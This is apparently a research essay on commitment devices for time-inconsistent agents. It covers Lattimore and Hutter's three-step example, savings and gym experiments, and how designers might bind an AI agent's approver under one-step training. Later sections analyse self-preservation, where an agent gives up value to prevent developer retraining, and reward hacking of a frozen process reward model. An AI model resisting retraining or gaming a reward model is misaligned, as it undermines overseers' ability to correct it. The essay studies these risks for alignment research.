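The three-step example from *Time Consistent Discounting* puts a price on commitment. Self 1 values stopping at 8, continuing and rushing at 5, and continuing and building at 9, but self 2 would rush, because it values rushing at 9 and building at 6. (The inequality printed in the paper applies self 1's weights to building by mistake, which would make self 2 indifferent.)

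A sophisticated self 1 stops and gets 8. If it could make self 2 build, it would get 9, so a device that did this would be worth 1 to it. Self 1 gives first-step rewards a weight of 2, so it would give up at most half a unit of immediate reward for the device.

The device could be a fine. Self 2 gives second-step rewards a weight of 3, so a fine of x on rushing lowers its value from 9 to 9 − 3x. Any fine above 1 makes self 2 build, so it never pays the fine. If rushing earned only 1 at the second step instead of 3, self 2 would value it at 3 and build without a device. A sophisticated agent therefore stops in the original problem and continues in the one with the smaller reward. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of problems to prove that a sophisticated agent can behave in ways that no single set of fixed weights would produce.

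The table shows how much different agents would pay for a device that guarantees building, measured by self 1's own weights.

| Agent | Expects without the device | Gets without the device | Would pay up to | Would gain from the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (self 2 shares self 1's weights) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Counts the current step only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

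The naive agent would gain the most from a commitment device but expects no benefit from one. Laibson (2018) likewise concludes in a lecture on commitment that naive agents prefer freedom if all else is equal. Partial foresight helps only a little. Suppose self 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that self 2 will rush. It then values continuing at 8.6, so it continues. It would give up at most 0.4 for a device that would actually gain it 4.

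For an agent that counts only the current step, any commitment device that lowers its present score is a pure loss. Under one-step training, the agent adopts a device only if the approver gives a high score for adopting it. The approver must first see the need for the device, and approvers are often people, so it matters how well people recognise when they need to bind themselves.

### Savings accounts, work and a gym

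Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered 710 of them an account that allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in this restriction. Of the clients offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened it.

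The survey had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27.5% were more patient in the second choice. Women who answered this way were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, although the estimate was only marginally significant. The difference for men was small and could have been due to chance. Clients who were more patient in the first choice were no more likely to open the account, so careless answers probably don't explain the link between answering the second choice more patiently and opening the account.

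After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered an account than in a control group, a difference of roughly 80% of their starting savings. Another group received the same visit encouraging them to save, but no offer of an account. Compared with this group, clients offered an account had an average gain statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they were 5.6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all, a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit. But when 110 accounts reached their chosen date, all but one of the clients left the money in.

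Choices about money may understate how inconsistent people are over time. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to divide real work between dates and later let them reconsider. They found considerably more inconsistency than in a companion study with money, which showed very little. Scoring an agent's steps is also work, so the work study is closer to an approver's situation. People who were more present-biased about work were more likely to want a binding commitment, but commitment was popular only when people didn't have to pay for it.

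People also use free commitment devices outside the laboratory. In *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, Acland and Chow (2025) gave players of an online game a way to limit their own play. About a quarter used it, and the typical user did so about 60% of the time.

However, someone who accepts a commitment device may not want to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they made enough visits over four weeks. The conditional payment could never leave them with more money, so accepting it looks like a wish for self-control. For a target of 8 visits, 64% accepted it, compared with 49% for 12 visits and 32% for 16.

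The researchers then offered the same people $80 if they stayed *below* each target, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Among those who took a contract to go more often, nearly half also took the opposite contract with the same target. Nobody could need both for self-control, and Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth or felt some pressure to accept.

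The researchers also measured the wish for self-control in another way. For someone who expects to visit eight times, a small rise in the payment per visit should be worth eight times that rise. Any extra value they place on it reflects how much they want to change their own behaviour. By this measure, people wanted to visit more and would have paid $1.78 to $3.00 for each extra visit, but the measure hardly predicted who took the contracts. People became 8 points less likely to commit when the researchers told them about their past visits and how much members tend to overestimate future ones. This makes sense if they now expected to miss the target and lose the money.

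The contracts increased attendance by about 3.5 visits among people who wanted a 12-visit contract and received one. But 35% of people who accepted a contract missed the target, and others put off their visits and crammed them in at the end. Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting a contract left people worse off by an average of $8 to $19, depending on the target. They also estimate that simply paying people for each visit would increase attendance by the same amount at a lower cost to society.

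### When a commitment is too weak

People can also choose commitment devices that are too weak. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which John let low-income savers choose their own instalment plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the savers defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties they chose may have been too small.

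The same thing can happen in the three-step example. Suppose self 1 expects self 2 to give second-step rewards a weight of 2, when the true weight is 3. Self 1 sets a fine of 0.6 on rushing, expecting self 2 to value rushing at 4.8 and building at 5, and therefore to build. Self 2 actually values rushing at 7.2 and building at 6, so it rushes and pays the fine. Self 1 gets 4.4, less than both the 5 it would have got by continuing with no device and the 8 it could have had by stopping.

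A reviewer might make this mistake by requiring himself to write an explanation whenever he departs from the plan. If the explanation takes a minute, he will probably still depart whenever he is tempted, and will also spend a minute writing each time.

### Why the demand is low

Even people with perfect foresight may have little reason to commit. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, models someone with one task to do, which is more burdensome on busy days. Each day they learn how burdensome it would be that day, then either do it or wait, with a fixed penalty for each day of waiting. Before the first day, they can commit to doing the task on that day, however busy it turns out to be.

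In Laibson's main illustration, β is 0.7, the task is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40 on a given day, and waiting costs $5 a day. The table gives the expected total cost of the task and any delay, both in this case and when waiting costs $15 a day.

| Cost of each day's delay | No present bias | Present-biased and free to choose | Committed to the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15.00 | $15.97 | $20.00 |
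| $15 | $19.64 | $21.31 | $20.00 |

When delay costs $5, present bias adds about $1 because the person sometimes waits when they should act. Committing would add about $4 more, because they would have to do the task even on a day when it cost them $40. When delay costs $15, committing saves $1.31, but the saving disappears if a contract takes $5 worth of time and money to arrange. Someone who thinks their β is 0.85 expects to save only 4 cents but would save $1.73.

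An example from Laibson's lecture helps explain why the loss from present bias is often small. Effort e reduces a person's well-being by ½e² now and raises it by e later. The best effort is 1, which gives a net gain of ½, but a present-biased person chooses e = β and loses (1 − β)² of that gain. The loss is 9% when β is 0.7. Cheung and colleagues' pooled estimate of β for money is 0.938, which gives a loss of 0.4%. The loss is small because slightly reducing effort from its best level barely changes the net gain.

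This argument depends on the size of the bias, which many experiments may underestimate. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. The argument also depends on small errors staying small, but repeated delays can turn a slight bias into a large loss, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's 20-period example showed.

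People may also put off work because they overestimate how much they will get done later. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors found experimental support for this explanation, and they suggest that showing people their past choices could reduce procrastination. An approver could use the same remedy. If the reviewer who keeps postponing encryption sees that he put it off until the release on each of his last five projects, he may insist on it at the first step without any binding rule.

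Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that people can end up bound by restrictions without wanting to be. They may join organisations because the members have done well, even if they do not understand that the organisation's restrictions are part of the reason. Developers could find useful restrictions in the same way, by comparing projects finished under several approval schemes and keeping the scheme with the best record. They would not have to diagnose the approver's inconsistency first.

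### Devices set by designers

Under one-step training, the approver's scores determine how the agent acts at each step, so designers can commit the agent to a plan by committing the approver to it. Committing the agent alone would achieve less, because training reinforces any departures from the plan that the approver starts to approve.

| Device | Problem it prevents | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
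| A written standard that fixes the weight of each step | The approver's standards shift as the work proceeds | The standard may be wrong or may not cover a case |
| A frozen approver | The approver learns or changes between steps | The approver may still discount inconsistently |
| Approval of a whole plan in advance | Later steps follow a different plan | The plan may have a fault that nobody has noticed |

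Freezing the approver is the easiest of these devices when the approver is a model, but it does not guarantee consistency. In the encryption example, a frozen model with β = 0.8 that predicted that it would keep to its plan would postpone the encryption at every step, just as the human reviewer did, and the cost would rise from 0.22 to 0.30. The model would apply the same discount function each time, and that function causes the reversal. Designers could avoid the problem by having the frozen model rank complete ways of finishing the project once, at the start, and deriving every later score from that ranking.

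Freezing an approver also leaves its errors uncorrected. If it overvalues some kind of action, the agent has all of training to find that action. The language models that learned to write empty steps for high scores were exploiting a fixed process reward model.

A plan approved in advance helps most when approvers disagree about how to continue. In the example of the two half-built designs, this disagreement left the agent with only 0.2. Suppose the first reviewer instead approves a plan that lists the four steps of design A, and the second reviewer scores each action by whether it carries out the next step. The agent then finishes A and earns 1. The second reviewer only needs to know whether the agent has followed the plan, not how to build A. In these examples, using a plan to coordinate two reviewers who want the same things adds 0.8, while fixing the weights in the encryption example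 adds at most 0.08. For a long project with several approvers, coordination is probably the better reason to fix a plan.

Approving a whole plan has a drawback even if nothing unexpected happens. Planning becomes a single step, and the agent scores well by writing a plan that looks good. For a long project, that step may well be too large for the approver to judge accurately. A short plan is easier to judge but leaves more undecided. The plan "write tests, then code", for example, doesn't prevent the agent from copying the postal rates into every test.

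### Devices an agent might choose

An agent that works on files can leave notes for its later selves. A note helps if the later self would otherwise forget an instruction or repeat work. It does not resolve a conflict, because the later self can ignore it. In the three-step example, self 2 still values rushing at 9 and building at 6 after reading a note with the instruction "build".

The agent could set up a stronger device by changing the project. For example, when it writes the tests, it could add one that fails if the program stores addresses without encryption. The coding self would then lose part of its score for leaving the encryption out. This restriction is safer than one hidden in the agent's workings because the approver can read the test and decide whether the restriction is a good one. But a later self that can edit the test file can remove the test, so the device binds only if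 something else protects the file.

The most powerful device would be for the agent to rewrite itself. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) studied this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. An agent that judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time has a reason to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. An agent that overlooks how a change would affect its later behaviour may change itself carelessly. Everitt et al. concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees these effects and judges them by its present goal. Such an agent would not want to change its goal, because its later self would then stop pursuing the present one.

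That conclusion is about keeping a goal, but an agent with inconsistent preferences and the same foresight has a reason to change its later selves. Self 1 could replace self 2's weights with its own, which are 1 for the second step and 2 for the third. Self 2 would then value building at 7 and rushing at 3, so it would build. The change is worth 1 to self 1, the same as any other effective commitment device. It makes the agent consistent by making the first self's weights permanent, whether or not those weights were good.

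A consistent agent may also want a commitment device, to stop its developers from changing it. Suppose all its selves share self 1's weights, and the developers plan to retrain it after the first step so that it uses self 2's original weights. Self 1 then faces the same three values, 5, 8 and 9, and would give up as much as 1 unit of value to prevent the retraining. For an agent that cares about the whole episode, a correction from outside disrupts its plan as much as a change in its own preferences would. An agent that counts only the current step would give up nothing to prevent either.

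Experimenters could therefore learn something from whether an agent gives up score to restrict its later steps. If one-step training has completely shaped its motives, the agent should never do this. But the gym experiment suggests offering devices in both directions, such as one that forces the coding step to use thorough tests and one that forces it to use thin tests. An agent that gives up score for only one of them probably cares about how the later step goes. If it does so for both, it more likely misunderstood the offer or learned to accept whatever it is offered.

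### Leaving room for correction

A binding device also prevents changes that the first self would have wanted. A plan in Lattimore and Hutter's sense would avoid this problem because it covers every possible history. But nobody can write such a plan for a real software project, so a practical device fixes some actions regardless of what the agent later finds out.

Suppose that in the three-step example, with probability p, the agent discovers at the second step that building will earn nothing at the third. If a rigid commitment device forces it to build anyway, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which self 1 values at 3. If the agent is free to rush in that case, self 1 values the outcome at 5.

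| Option | Value to self 1 | Value when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 8 | 8 |
| Continue with a rigid device | 9 − 6p | 7.8 |
| Continue with a device that allows rushing if building has failed | 9 − 4p | 8.2 |

The rigid device is better than stopping only if p is below 1 in 6, while the device with an exception is better than stopping if p is below 1 in 4. The exception does not make self 1 worse off, provided self 2 can use it only when building really has failed.

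The savings accounts in the Philippines had exceptions of this kind. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Nobody did so in the first six months. The exceptions worked because the bank could check a document without asking how much the client wanted the money.

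An approver needs evidence that others can check before changing an agreed design. If the coding step reveals that a library's licence forbids commercial use, anyone can confirm this by reading the licence. If the approver just finds the design less attractive than he did last week, he may have noticed a real flaw or he may be giving too much weight to the present, and he will have trouble telling which. A second person could decide whether to change the design, or the approver could list in advance the findings that would justify a change.

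The balance also depends on how much the designers trust the first judgement. If an approver commits to a plan and then notices that its tests are too thin to catch serious faults, a rigid device makes him approve code that he now distrusts. The resulting loss could be far larger than the few per cent that present bias typically causes in Laibson's examples. Rigid commitment is therefore hard to justify unless the designers have checked that the approver's reversals are frequent and harmful. A default in favour of the plan, with exceptions for new evidence, keeps most of the benefit.

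### Keeping to a plan without a device

Some philosophers think a rational agent can often keep to a plan without being forced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that a rational agent follows the way of deciding that best serves its concerns overall, rather than always choosing the action that best serves them at the time. This sometimes requires carrying out a plan after the agent's preferences have turned against it, which McClennen calls *resolute choice*.

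In the three-step example, a resolute agent continues, intending to build, and then builds. Self 1 gets 9 without giving up any value for a commitment device. Self 2 gets to build, which it values at 6. If self 1 had expected self 2 to rush, self 1 would have stopped, and self 2 would have received nothing from either remaining step. Both selves therefore do better than they would under the sophisticated agent's plan.

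One objection is that self 1 has already continued by the time self 2 has to choose. Self 2 can take the 9 from rushing, and nothing it does can make self 1 stop. Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle* raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before it is time to drink, so drinking brings you only the illness. But if you know that you won't drink the toxin, you can hardly intend to drink it. Gauthier and McClennen accept that it is rational to form the plan and then drink. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against their theory.

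The appeal to shared benefit also covers only some cases. Suppose stopping earned 2 instead of 4, so that self 1 valued it at 4. Self 1 would then continue even if it expected self 2 to rush. Self 1 would still value building at 4 more than rushing, but building would leave self 2 with 6 instead of 9. Self 2 would not benefit from being resolute, so self 1 would again need a commitment device.

Bratman's account of planning gives self 2 a different reason. He holds that planners are under some rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that they should consider how they will see things once the plan is over. A self looking back from the third step would be glad to have the 3 from building and would regret having rushed. This reason applies whatever self 1 would otherwise have done. His account also gives a more ordinary answer to the toxin puzzle, since someone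 who drank would regret it the next day.

Plans matter even when nobody's preferences change. The philosopher John Broome discusses the biblical story in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose the values of obeying God and saving Isaac are so different that neither is better, but they aren't equal either. Abraham could reasonably set out to obey, then reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But by then he has damaged Isaac's trust, so it would have been better never to leave home. He would avoid this outcome if he treated his first decision as settled. A reviewer who can't rank two software designs faces a milder version of the problem. He could approve either one, but switching between them wastes the work already done.

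Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that plans are so important. On their account, the self-torturer only has to stop at some acceptable point, whether or not he chose it beforehand. This is of limited help to an approver, who still has to decide which step to mark down. A limit agreed in advance at least settles that. In later work, Bratman moves away from the idea that rational people act against their present preferences, and suggests that they may instead be under rational pressure to change those preferences.

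It is also hard to tell a resolute agent from a naive one at the first step, because both continue and both intend to build. They differ only at the second step, so an agent that relies on its own resolve needs some evidence that it has kept to such plans before. Trainers can supply the resolve that a person would have to supply themselves. If the approver scores the second step by whether it fits the accepted plan, and makes exceptions only for new evidence, one-step training teaches the agent to build even though it has no resolve of its own. The approver still has to be resolute enough to keep scoring that way.
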